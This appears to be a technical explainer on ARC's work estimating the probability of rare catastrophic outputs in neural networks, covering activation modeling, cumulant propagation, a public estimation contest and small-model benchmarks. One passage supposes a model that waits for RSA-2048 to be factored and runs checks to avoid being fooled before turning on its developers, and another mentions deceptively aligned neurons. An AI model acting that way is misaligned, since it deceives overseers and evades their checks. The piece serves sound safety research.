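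Researchers usually look for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions, called features. An SAE has more features than the layer has activations, but only a few are active on any one input. Researchers train it to reproduce the activations from a large sample of inputs as accurately as possible. If catastrophic inputs are very rare, the sample almost certainly contains none, so nothing in the training leads the SAE to learn the features that matter for a catastrophe.

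ARC's second method also uses features but does not use a sample. It represents the distribution at layer i with m feature vectors v₁, …, vₘ and, for each vⱼ, a distribution Qⱼ over how strongly that feature activates. To draw a set of activations, one draws a strength aⱼ independently from each Qⱼ and adds up a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ. ARC describes this as looking for a set of directions in which the presumption of independence approximately holds.

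The two ReLUs fit this description. Each ReLU output is a separate feature, the two outputs are independent, and Q₁ and Q₂ can match the distribution of a ReLU's output exactly, with half of the probability at zero. Adding two independent quantities with known distributions is routine, and here it gives the correct 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The method would also handle the detector that needs 20 directions at once, if each direction has its own feature and the features are independent.

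This method learns each layer's features from those of the layer before, whereas researchers usually train ordinary SAEs separately for each layer. The analyst treats the features at layer i as a full description of the activations there and considers the distribution that fᵢ would produce from them. The analyst then chooses the next layer's features to minimize the KL divergence between that distribution and the new approximation. The divergence is too hard to calculate, so ARC uses variational inference, a standard technique, to minimize a computable bound instead. The resulting training objective is very similar to an SAE's, except that it averages over the modeled distribution instead of a sample.

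A formula for the average can include events that no sample contains. Suppose a feature is active on one input in 10¹², with strength one million. An approximation that omits it has a squared error of 10¹² on that input, which adds 10⁻¹² × 10¹² = 1 to the average squared error. This is a large penalty if the activations normally have a variance of 1. A billion samples would have only a 0.1% chance of including the feature even once, and would otherwise show no penalty, whereas an exact formula always includes the full amount.

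Wu and colleagues make a similar argument about training. If a dangerous event is very rare but has a very high loss, ordinary training may never sample it, while training on a calculated average could still teach the network to avoid it. In both cases, the modeled distribution has to include the event. If the approximation at layer i has lost the feature, an exact calculation at layer i + 1 won't recover it.

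### Why a "lethality" feature can disappear

The method could lose a feature even when the calculation takes full account of it, because a feature can matter for catastrophes but hardly affect the loss. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which might be very useful for predicting whether the model is about to act catastrophically but almost useless for describing its activations on typical inputs. The million-strong feature above did affect the loss, because its enormous strength made up for its rarity, but a lethality feature could be no stronger than any other.

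The KL divergence weights every error by how often it occurs. Suppose the lethality feature is active with probability 10⁻¹², but an approximation gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁴. The estimate of catastrophe could then be too low by a factor of a trillion, but this error adds only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ to the divergence. If a harmless feature, such as one for French text, is active on 1% of inputs and the approximation puts its frequency at 0.9%, that error adds 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, about two million times as much. When the approximation can fit only a limited number of features, the training procedure will therefore fit the French feature more accurately and omit the lethality feature.

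More computation doesn't solve this problem, because even perfectly minimizing the divergence would lead to the same choice. The problem also differs from the one with ordinary SAEs, which never receive the information about rare events, because here the loss contains that information but gives it almost no weight.

ARC would therefore like to replace the KL divergence with a loss that is more sensitive to the differences that affect the probability of catastrophe. It considers how to define that loss precisely a major open question for this approach. The loss has to give more weight to the rare activations that make C fire many layers later, rather than to all rare events, since nearly all of those are harmless and there are far too many to model. But finding out which activations make C fire is a large part of estimating p.

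## Why modeling one layer at a time can fail

Layer-by-layer activation modeling has problems that a better loss would not fix. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the whole framework "fundamentally flawed", but presents it because it is easy to explain and still contains the core difficulty of the problem. ARC's main complaints are that the calculation discards information about how the network computed each activation, and that a probability distribution over activations is the wrong kind of object to base an estimate on.

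### One function computed twice

Thomas Read, a researcher at ARC, supplied the example of forgetting. It uses a function h that turns an input x into a single bit and returns 1 for half of all inputs. The function is pseudorandom, meaning fixed rules determine the bit, but the results look like coin flips to anyone who can't work through those rules. For example, h(x) could be the first bit of the SHA-256 hash of x.

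The network has two steps. The first takes x and outputs the pair (x, h(x)). The second receives a pair (x, y), computes h(x) again, and outputs 1 if the result equals y and 0 otherwise. Since y is h(x), the network outputs 1 on every input. (Each step stands for a block of many ordinary layers, because one layer of weights and ReLUs couldn't compute a hash.)

The layered estimate is 0.5. After the first step, an analyst has to model x and y with a distribution from some simple family. If h is complicated enough, no distribution in the family can express that y is h(x), so the best available description is that x follows D and y is an independent coin flip. Including covariances doesn't help, because a hash bit has practically no covariance with any single bit of x. At the second step, the analyst models h(x) as another independent coin flip, and two independent flips match half the time.

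Each approximation is accurate on its own, because h(x) and y really are both 1 half of the time. The trouble is in what they leave out. Let e₁ = y − ½ be the part that the first approximation ignores, and e₂ = h(x) − ½ the part that the second ignores. Both average zero. For any two bits, the expression ½ + 2e₁e₂ equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so the probability of a match is

½ + 2 × (the average of e₁e₂).

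The layered calculation implicitly treats errors at different layers as uncorrelated, so it sets the last average to zero. But here e₁ and e₂ are equal on every input, either both +½ or both −½. Their product is always ¼, and the probability is ½ + ½ = 1.

The error can be much larger than a factor of two. If the network computed each of 40 different functions of this kind twice, and a detector fired when all 40 pairs matched, the detector would fire every time. The layered estimate of the probability that it fires would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

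Joining M and C makes repeated computation more likely. Suppose the engineering assistant calculates the load on a beam, and the detector recalculates it as a check. Even if the two results always agree, an estimator that discards information about how the assistant got its figure could predict that they often differ.

### The cost of modeling every layer together

ARC hopes that an estimator could detect that both steps do the same computation, and then treat h(x) as a single shared coin flip. The two bits would always match, so the estimate would be 1, and the analyst wouldn't need to understand h. But this requires a description that covers both steps at once, so ARC concludes that an estimator must model all of the network's activations together.

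A commenter on ARC's post doubted that this would be computationally feasible. The commenter argued that even if the estimator tracked only the correlations between pairs of layers, the compute required would grow with the square of the number of M's parameters, making it similar to the compute used to train M. In practice it would probably be much higher, since C may be far larger than M. The estimator would also miss relationships that appear only among three or more layers.

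Xu replied that ARC wants the estimator to do only the work that training had to do. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, selects some correlations between layers and leaves others more or less random. The estimator would track the selected correlations and treat the rest as random, in the hope that M's behavior doesn't depend on their exact values. Xu did not give a procedure for telling the two kinds apart.

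The same commenter compared ARC's methods to interval propagation, which researchers use to prove that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer. Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper bound for each activation through the network, and it loses information in much the same way. If x lies between 0 and 1 and the network subtracts a copy of x from x, the result is always 0, but interval propagation can only guarantee that it lies between −1 and 1.

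The commenter had the impression that this loss of information makes the guarantees very weak. Xu answered that ARC wants best guesses instead of guarantees, and a best guess doesn't have to allow for the worst case at every layer. Covariance propagation, for example, gets the subtraction exactly right. Xu conceded that it is hard to know whether best guesses are reasonable, especially once developers train a model against them.

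### Impossible activations

ARC's other objection applies even if all the layers are modeled together. When a network runs, its activations are consistent, meaning that some input produces all of them. A modeled distribution must either give some probability to inconsistent activations or give them none, and ARC argues that both choices lead to bad estimates.

If the distribution allows inconsistent activations and the network contains checks that real activations always pass, as in Read's example, the estimator will predict that these checks sometimes fail. For example, the sum of two ReLUs is never negative, but under the Gaussian matched to it, a detector that fires on negative sums would have an estimated 17% chance of firing. A better approximation might reduce this to 0.01%, but an error of that size would still hide a real risk of one in a billion.

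If the distribution allows only consistent activations, each set of activations comes from some input. The analyst can therefore trace the probabilities back to the inputs and obtain an input distribution, D′. The estimate is exactly the probability of catastrophe under D′, so the analyst can't use this method to make reasonable guesses about triggers they can't find.

### One hidden trigger among N inputs

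Eric Neyman, also at ARC, supplied the example. Somebody picks a function at random from a collection of functions that turn each of N possible inputs into 0 or 1. Half of the time, the chosen function returns 0 for every input. The rest of the time, it returns 1 for a single input, the trigger. Telling the two kinds apart is computationally hard. (ARC thinks that a suitable collection of logical formulas would probably have these properties.)

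If all N inputs are equally likely, the true probability of a 1 is either 0 or 1/N. An analyst who can't tell which kind of function this is should average the two:

½ × 0 + ½ × 1/N = 1/(2N).

With N = 10³⁰, this is 5 × 10⁻³¹. The figure is wrong for every individual function but right on average. Suppose a detector fires if any of a million independently chosen functions returns 1. About half a million of them have a trigger, so the true probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. Adding up a million estimates of 5 × 10⁻³¹ gives the same number.

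An estimator restricted to consistent activations can't reach this answer. Its estimate is exact for D′, so it can be above zero only if D′ includes an input on which the function returns 1. A positive estimate would therefore prove that the function has a trigger, which in this example is hard to establish by assumption. The estimator must return 0 in nearly every case, so its estimates for the million cases add up to about zero.

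An estimator that produces 1/(2N) has to give some weight to logically inconsistent possibilities, such as a trigger in a function that doesn't have one. But it can give almost no weight to any particular inconsistency, because the network might check for it. The analyst in Neyman's example meets both requirements by giving probability ½ to there being a trigger somewhere, but only 1/(2N) to any particular input being the trigger.

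### Moments that match no distribution

To avoid this problem, ARC suggests dropping the requirement for a distribution over activations. An estimator could track only high-level properties, such as moments, which are the averages of activations and of their powers and products. It would calculate the probability of catastrophe from those properties, even if no single distribution could have all of them. ARC would accept this as long as nobody knew of a specific inconsistency among the properties.

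Estimated moments can look valid even when no distribution over the activations could produce them. Suppose three activations a, b and c are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the estimator puts the average of each product, ab, bc and ca, at −½. These are valid covariances, and there is a Gaussian that has them. But the sum of three odd numbers is odd, so (a + b + c)² is always at least 1, while the moments imply that it averages 3 + 2 × (−3/2) = 0. The moments also imply that each pair of activations differs three quarters of the time, which gives an average of 2.25 differing pairs, slightly more than the maximum of two that can differ at once.

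The Alignment Research Center mentions the sum-of-squares algorithm as an example of what such a procedure might look like. This algorithm requires the square of any expression, up to a chosen degree, to average at least zero. Squares of simple sums don't reveal the problem above, but (1 + ab + bc + ca)² does. When a, b and c are each ±1, this square equals 4(1 + ab + bc + ca), and its average calculated from the moments is −2.

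Higher degrees rule out more impossible moments but involve many more moments in total. A layer with 10,000 activations has about 4 × 10¹⁴ fourth-order moments, so an estimator would have to choose which ones to track. In 2024, ARC described this approach in general terms and did not specify an algorithm.

### Ten checks with a common cause

One commenter came up with the example of a model that waits until somebody factors RSA-2048 before it acts against its developers. Such a model might run several checks to make sure nobody is fooling it, such as multiplying the claimed factors together, looking for news reports, and seeing whether banks have replaced their encryption.

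Suppose there are ten checks, and each passes on one input in a hundred. If they pass only when the factorization is genuine, they all pass together, and the model turns on its developers with probability 1/100. An estimator that treats the checks as independent gets

(1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is too low by a factor of 10¹⁸. With k checks the factor is 100ᵏ⁻¹, so the error grows exponentially. Each extra check makes the model harder to fool and the estimated risk a hundred times smaller, while the true risk stays the same.

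The problem remains even if the checks sometimes disagree. If a genuine factorization appears in one input in a hundred, and each check independently misses it 5% of the time, all ten checks pass on 60% of the genuine cases, so the true probability that all ten pass is about 0.6%.

Keeping information about earlier layers does not solve this problem, because the ten checks could all be in the same layer. The estimator still has to detect that they respond to the same event. Sampling may not show this either, since nobody can currently produce an input that contains the factors. The commenter expected the pattern to be fairly common even without exotic triggers. It arises whenever one cause produces many pieces of evidence and a network combines them to infer the cause.

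Ignoring correlations can also make an estimate too high. In another of the commenter's examples, a model invents fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but never gives real ones. An estimator that can't capture how the model distinguishes real instructions from fake ones would overestimate the danger.

The commenter worried that the estimates must be very accurate, which requires some understanding of the input, but the method is purely algorithmic and lacks the flexible intelligence of people or language models. The method may still be possible, because gradient descent is also purely algorithmic and it produced the model's understanding. The commenter nevertheless gave the plan a fairly low probability of success. Xu agreed, and thought it "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped". As a fallback, he said that ARC was open to learning some things empirically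 and using an algorithm only for the last part of the estimate.

### Which methods the objections affect

Forgetting is a problem only for methods that summarize one layer and calculate the next from the summary. Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition avoids it by modeling the model's final token scores directly from samples, so no errors build up between layers. According to the slides for *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, the analyst collects these scores on a set of inputs and splits each list of scores into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. The analyst then combines every such part with every remainder, so a thousand samples give a million combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the target token has the highest score.

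The consistency dilemma still applies to it, as to any method that represents activations with a probability distribution. A part from one input and a remainder from another may add up to scores that no input produces. The objection about repeated checks applies more broadly, to every estimator that assumes independence. Even an estimator that tracks moments has to assume something about the moments it leaves out. Importance sampling doesn't assume independence, but it has to find inputs that pass all the checks.

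### ARC's later answers

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more specific goal of beating random sampling at understanding what networks output. This work is based on the matching sampling principle, the belief that for any architecture and degree of precision, some estimator based on a network's internals performs at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that architecture (*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher).

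That average makes the problem easier. Wu and colleagues still work layer by layer, using cumulants (statistics that begin with the mean and covariance), but their theorem only requires the estimate to be good on average over random weights, as the layers become very wide. Random weights would almost never make two layers compute the same complicated function, or ten neurons detect the same event, so success on these networks is little evidence that the method would work on Read's example or the RSA-2048 model. Carrying cumulants forward does resemble the workaround ARC proposed in 2024, because a list of cumulants that stops at some order above the second usually matches no distribution.

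For trained networks, ARC now wants to give the estimator "advice" about their structure. According to the 2026 post, breaking a model into simple pieces isn't enough, because many neurons together can be deceptively aligned even though a single neuron can't. The pieces must also be unable to "conspire". In practice, many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that a well-informed but computationally limited observer would consider uncorrelated.

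The post's example is the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 1,000 computed scores add up to 40. Sampling would estimate the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. ARC's estimator starts from zero and presumes that the scores are uncorrelated, so the known scores don't change its estimate of zero for the others. It therefore estimates the average as 40/2³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

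According to the post, such an estimator could perform terribly if the presumption is false. ARC claims that an argument would then exist that explains the failure, and that somebody could give this argument to the estimator as advice. In Read's network, the advice would be that both steps compute h. For the RSA-2048 model, it would be that all ten checks respond to the same event.

ARC plans to gather this advice by watching training as it adds structure to the weights. Starting after training may be too late, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If the two copies of h were scrambled this way, it might be impossible to tell from the finished weights that they match.

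A researcher who had rejoined ARC wrote in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's critique that ARC hopes to explain a trillion-parameter network with a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters, plus some extra advice for very specific questions. Such an explanation would grow in proportion to the network instead of with its square, which would partly answer the earlier objection about scaling. But ARC has yet to show that it can find one. ARC wrote in a 2026 post that it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

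## Higher-order statistics in wide random networks

A layer-by-layer calculation should work best in a wide network with random weights, where the repeated computation in Read's example is very unlikely. Wu and colleagues studied this case in a May 2026 paper. They extended covariance propagation to statistics beyond the covariance and compared the extended method with sampling at equal compute.

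The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer is an n × n matrix of weights followed by an activation function such as a ReLU. The network's width is n, and L is the number of hidden layers, meaning those with an activation function. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers. Each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to set weights before training.

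The estimator takes the weights of one particular network and estimates the average of each output over random inputs. Most theory of wide networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. An average is a suitable target because p is the average of an output that is always 0 or 1.

### Cumulants beyond the covariance

Write E[X] for the average of X. Cumulants, written κ, are statistics that break averages of products into parts. The first two orders satisfy

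E[Xᵢ] = κ(Xᵢ)

E[XᵢXⱼ] = κ(Xᵢ)κ(Xⱼ) + κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the covariances. At every order, the average of a product of variables is a sum over all the ways of splitting the variables into groups, where each split contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. Three variables can be split in five ways. One of these keeps all three together and contributes κ(X₁, X₂, X₃), so this cumulant is the average of X₁X₂X₃ minus the contributions of the other four. For a Gaussian, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero.

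Suppose a and b are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and c = ab. Then a, b and c have the same means and covariances as three independent ±1 coin flips. A detector that fires when abc = 1 fires on every input here, but would fire only 50% of the time on independent flips. Covariance propagation can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only means and covariances. The third-order cumulant κ(a, b, c) does differ between them, since it equals 1 here and 0 for independent flips.

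### Approximating the activation function

Cumulants pass through a matrix multiplication by an exact formula, like the one for covariances. Activation functions are harder. If the function were a polynomial, one could multiply everything out and get an exact but long answer. A ReLU isn't a polynomial, so Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. Wherever one cuts the series off, the result is the best polynomial of that degree, judged by its average squared error. For a ReLU with a standard normal input z, the series begins

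0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

The approximation is good where inputs usually fall and can be poor far from the mean.

A detector that fires above a threshold has a Hermite expansion too. If the detector's input has standard deviation σ and third cumulant κ₃, and the threshold lies z standard deviations above the mean, keeping the first correction gives the estimate

1 − Φ(z) + (κ₃/6σ³)(z² − 1)φ(z).

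The term 1 − Φ(z) is the Gaussian estimate from covariance propagation. In the earlier example of two ReLUs and a threshold of 5, which is 5.09 standard deviations above the mean, that estimate was 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, too low by a factor of about 1,100. The third cumulant of the sum is 0.653, and including it raises the estimate to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, still too low by a factor of 43. For a sum of 100 ReLUs with a threshold the same number of standard deviations above the mean, the correction reduces the error from a factor of 13 to about 3.

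Correcting for the third cumulant doesn't make the estimate accurate in the far tail. With two ReLUs and a threshold of 8, the corrected estimate is still too low by a factor of about 44 million.

### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues introduced the method, cumulant propagation, for arithmetic circuits in 2022, and the new paper works out a version for MLPs. The analyst first chooses a maximum order K. The calculation starts with the cumulants of the input distribution, which has zero means, an identity covariance matrix, and zero higher cumulants, and then goes through the network.

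1. At each matrix multiplication, the algorithm updates the cumulants of every order up to K. A cumulant of order k involves k neurons, so this step applies the weight matrix k times.
2. At each activation function, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones and the coefficients of the Hermite expansion. The exact formula is an infinite sum over the ways of linking the neurons involved, and the algorithm keeps only the terms that matter most in a wide network.
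3. After the last matrix multiplication, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated output means.

With K = 2, the algorithm is a simplified form of covariance propagation. To compute the covariance between two neurons after a ReLU, it multiplies their covariance before the ReLU by each neuron's probability of being on. Wright and colleagues' exact formula has further terms, but these make little difference in a wide random network.

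The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general strategy as alternating between "deduction" steps, which do part of a calculation exactly, and "projection" steps, which simplify the result before it becomes too complex to work with. In cumulant propagation, both kinds of step happen together.

### Neurons that appear twice

The obvious version of this algorithm fails because a cumulant may involve the same neuron more than once. For instance, κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ) is the variance of neuron i. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so it shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance doesn't.

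This matters when the algorithm drops terms. In Wright and colleagues' series for the covariance of two ReLUs, the first term is ρ/4, where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. At width 256, a typical ρ might be 1/16, and the first term gives 98% of the total. For a neuron paired with itself, ρ is 1. The first term is then 0.25, while the true variance is 0.341, so keeping only that term makes the variance 27% too small. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error, and a wrong variance leads to wrong means at the next layer.

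Wu and colleagues correct this by treating repeated neurons separately. They calculate each variance with an exact formula for Gaussian inputs, like the earlier one for a ReLU, instead of truncating the series. In the general version, they calculate cumulants of powers of the activations, in which every neuron appears only once, and derive the cumulants they need from these.

The algorithm makes a second adjustment for odd K. When K is 3, the target mean squared error is about 1/n³, but fourth-order cumulants whose neurons come in pairs, such as κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ), can have squares of about 1/n². These cumulants are too large to ignore, and tracking them individually would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm keeps only their sum, a single number.

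When the team removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its summary of the paper, that it found these details only because its goal was to beat random sampling.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let ε² be the mean squared error that the analyst is willing to accept. Random sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, each with about n² multiplications per layer, so its running time grows like n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove two results for networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights. The basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. A faster version takes time of order n/ε², provided that ε² is at most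 of order 1/n². For small enough errors, it therefore beats sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. (In both results, ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.)

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ, and the basic algorithm takes time nᴷ⁺¹. Sampling needs nᴷ runs for the same accuracy, taking time nᴷ⁺² in total, so the basic algorithm is n times faster for errors of exactly this size. But K has to be a whole number, so an analyst who wants an error only slightly below 1/n² has to use K = 3. The result is then more accurate than necessary, and the extra computation can cancel the whole advantage over sampling. The faster version stores the cumulants of order 3 and above in a compressed form, which saves another factor of n without changing the answer.

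The guarantee holds on average and in the limit of large width, so it allows large errors on a few networks, and its constants could be large. The proofs also require polynomial activations, which ReLU is not, so they don't cover most of the networks in the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe more work would extend them.

### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4 and five sets of random weights. For ground truth, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications.

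In networks of width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the faster algorithm was about 1,000 times better than sampling. With 4 hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times better, and with 8 it became worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, was 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling. Results were similar for networks with GELU and tanh, two other common activation functions. In narrow networks, all versions did poorly, and raising K sometimes made the estimate worse.

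Depth hurts because the algorithm's error grows from layer to layer, while sampling error doesn't. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, as a multiple of the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly follow this curve. Sampling with N inputs has an error of exactly 1/N on the same scale, so if the constant were 1, the algorithm would be as accurate as (n/L)ᴷ samples. The leading terms of the published FLOP counts give the number of samples that would cost as much. For K = 4 and width 256, the comparison is:

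| Hidden layers | Costs as much as | As accurate as |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 million samples | 270 million samples |
| 4 | 3.2 million samples | 17 million samples |
| 8 | 6.4 million samples | 1 million samples |

The constant isn't really 1, and the measured advantages at 2 and 4 layers are larger than these figures. But the formula explains why the advantage disappears at about 8 layers.

The algorithms' advantage over sampling is also smaller in running time than in FLOPs. On current graphics processors, they still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but often lost with more. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker running times mainly to a small share of the operations, which they had implemented inefficiently in Python. This problem seems fixable, unlike the growth of the error with depth.

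### A contest on deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that these methods "break down as the depth grows". ARC set up this public contest with AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions, to find better methods. Contestants estimate the average activations of random networks within a fixed FLOP budget, using any method, including sampling.

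The warm-up round opened on May 28, 2026, with networks of width 256 and 8 layers. In June, Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and set a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per network, enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). By the rough formula above, cumulant propagation with K = 3 would need about twice that budget and be only as accurate as sampling with 512 runs. Contestants therefore needed a different method or a much better version of cumulant propagation.

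One contestant, skibidi toilet (2026), proposed an estimator in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the average over Gaussian inputs is a known constant times the average over all directions. The estimator approximates the average over directions with cubature, which here means evaluating the network at carefully chosen points. It is closer to sampling than to cumulant propagation because it still runs the network.

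A method like this could score well without helping the Alignment Research Center (ARC) work out a network's behavior from its weights. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC awards separate prizes for the ideas that most improve its understanding, and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque code optimized by language models. AIcrowd scheduled the results for October 1, 2026, and planned a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December.

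### Estimating a rare output

The test closest to estimating p used networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with the threshold detector described earlier, which fires when its input is above 3. Because the weights are random, the detector fires often for some neurons and very rarely for others. They used 205 sets of random weights and grouped the results by the true probability, with each group covering a factor of ten. They then measured the typical error in each group as a percentage of the typical probability.

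The faster algorithm with K = 3 used about as much compute as sampling with N = 5,695 inputs. Sampling has a relative error of about 1/√(Np), which reaches 100% at p = 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Always guessing zero gives the same error. Below that probability, sampling is worse than guessing zero because it greatly overestimates the probability on the rare occasions when it finds the event.

Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Sampling would need about 6.3 million inputs for the same accuracy, roughly 1,100 times the budget. The algorithm outperformed every baseline until probabilities fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. For rarer events, no method was much better than guessing zero.

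Two of the baselines help explain this result. One estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assumed the input was Gaussian, much like one of the methods in Wu and Hilton's 2024 paper. Calculating the mean and variance by cumulant propagation instead of sampling made little difference, so most of the error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. The other baseline also estimated the third cumulant from samples. It was more accurate than the Gaussian baseline but less accurate than full cumulant propagation, which calculates the third cumulant more accurately than sampling does with 5,695 samples.

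This is good evidence that following a distribution through a network can find probabilities that sampling misses with the same amount of compute. These probabilities are still large enough to measure by brute-force sampling, though. In 2³⁴ runs, an event of probability 2 × 10⁻⁸ occurs more than 300 times. The event is also very simple, since the detector only compares one number with 3. A catastrophe detector would itself be a trained network whose output would depend on many neurons together.

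The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied a rare event of that kind, in which all the output neurons of Hilton's one-layer network are on at once. ARC estimates the probability of this event by adding one neuron's condition at a time and simplifying the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final answer. For random weights, ARC reports that this method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

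### Training on the estimate

A developer can also use the estimates for training. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, and cumulant propagation estimates the loss in a way that lets this effect be calculated. Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They call their version mechanistic distillation because it estimates the loss from the weights instead of from sampled inputs.

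The teacher was a random network of width 16, and the student's hidden layers had width 8. Both had 4 hidden layers. The loss is the average squared difference between a teacher output A and the matching student output B, which is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The last term depends on how the two networks' outputs vary together, so the team placed the networks side by side, gave both the same input, and ran cumulant propagation with K = 2 on the combined network. The combined network's covariance matrix includes the covariances between the teacher's activations and the student's.

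Wu and colleagues trained one student this way for 256 steps and another by ordinary training, which estimated the loss at each step from 36 random inputs, using about the same amount of computation. Mechanistic distillation worked but was slightly less efficient. One possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as it learns, so the algorithm's guarantees no longer apply. They also point out that random sampling errors can average out over many steps, whereas an error built into the formula may push the weights in the same direction every time.

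Training a model to copy a tiny random network is very different from training one to avoid catastrophes. The experiment's loss also didn't depend on a rare event, so the results can't show whether mechanistic training would help a model avoid one.

### Structure that training adds

The main limitation is that the results cover only random weights. The algorithm starts from a Gaussian and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, which are the largest in a wide random network. In a trained network, a few specific higher-order cumulants may matter much more. For example, suppose training produces four neurons that behave like independent coin flips with values +1 or −1, and a fifth that is their product. Every cumulant of these neurons up to order 4 is the same as if all five were independent, so the algorithm with K = 4 can't detect the dependence. A layer of width 256 has about 9.5 billion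 different fifth-order cumulants, too many to track without knowing which ones matter.

Wu and colleagues propose treating the weights as the sum of a random part and a structured part that training selected because it lowers the loss. They draw on a distinction between structure and randomness described by the mathematician Terence Tao. In a simple case, training might add a strong response to one direction in an otherwise random matrix. The estimator would follow that direction in detail and handle the rest of the matrix with the methods for random networks. Wu and colleagues give no algorithm for separating the two parts and leave this to future work.

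The Alignment Research Center compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because nearly every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be an algorithm that, after every training step, updates the estimator's advice on which departures from a Gaussian to track. The advice might be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like an ordinary random draw. Finding such a distribution compresses the weights, because the distribution describes everything about them that isn't random.

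ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. If a network begins by computing a function of its weights that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, the important structure could be in the result instead of in the weights. Short descriptions can also be useless in practice. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned only by playing itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe its weights completely, but getting the weights from that description means repeating the training. The advice might therefore have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

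People would not need to understand this advice, because ARC wants an algorithm to use it to estimate how often C fires. The same approach would have to work for C, which also gets structure from training. Weights chosen to defeat the estimator are a further problem, and Wu and colleagues expect that handling them would also require access to the process that selected them.

Even for random weights, Wu and colleagues don't know whether any such method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in a network of fixed width as the allowed error goes to zero. Raising K indefinitely may not work in the second case. A commenter on *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) noted that many of the series involved never converge, so adding terms eventually makes the answer worse. The results also don't cover inputs known only through examples, such as real users' prompts, because the calculation needs a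 formula for D.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. Those goals include automatically finding explanations of trained networks and handling real-world data. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

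## Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) built the first benchmark on trained language models before the work on random networks. They tested two methods that search for inputs that trigger the event, and two that run the model on ordinary inputs and fit a distribution to its final activations or scores. None of the four methods uses layer-by-layer modeling.

### The benchmark

The target models are three transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They are 512 activations wide and were trained on web text and Python code. A "catastrophe" occurs when a model gives its highest score to one chosen token.

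Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces Python tokens ending in a colon, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. In every distribution, the tokens are independent of each other, so the distribution of English words produces jumbled words instead of sentences. Importance sampling requires the probability of each input, which is easy to calculate when the tokens are independent.

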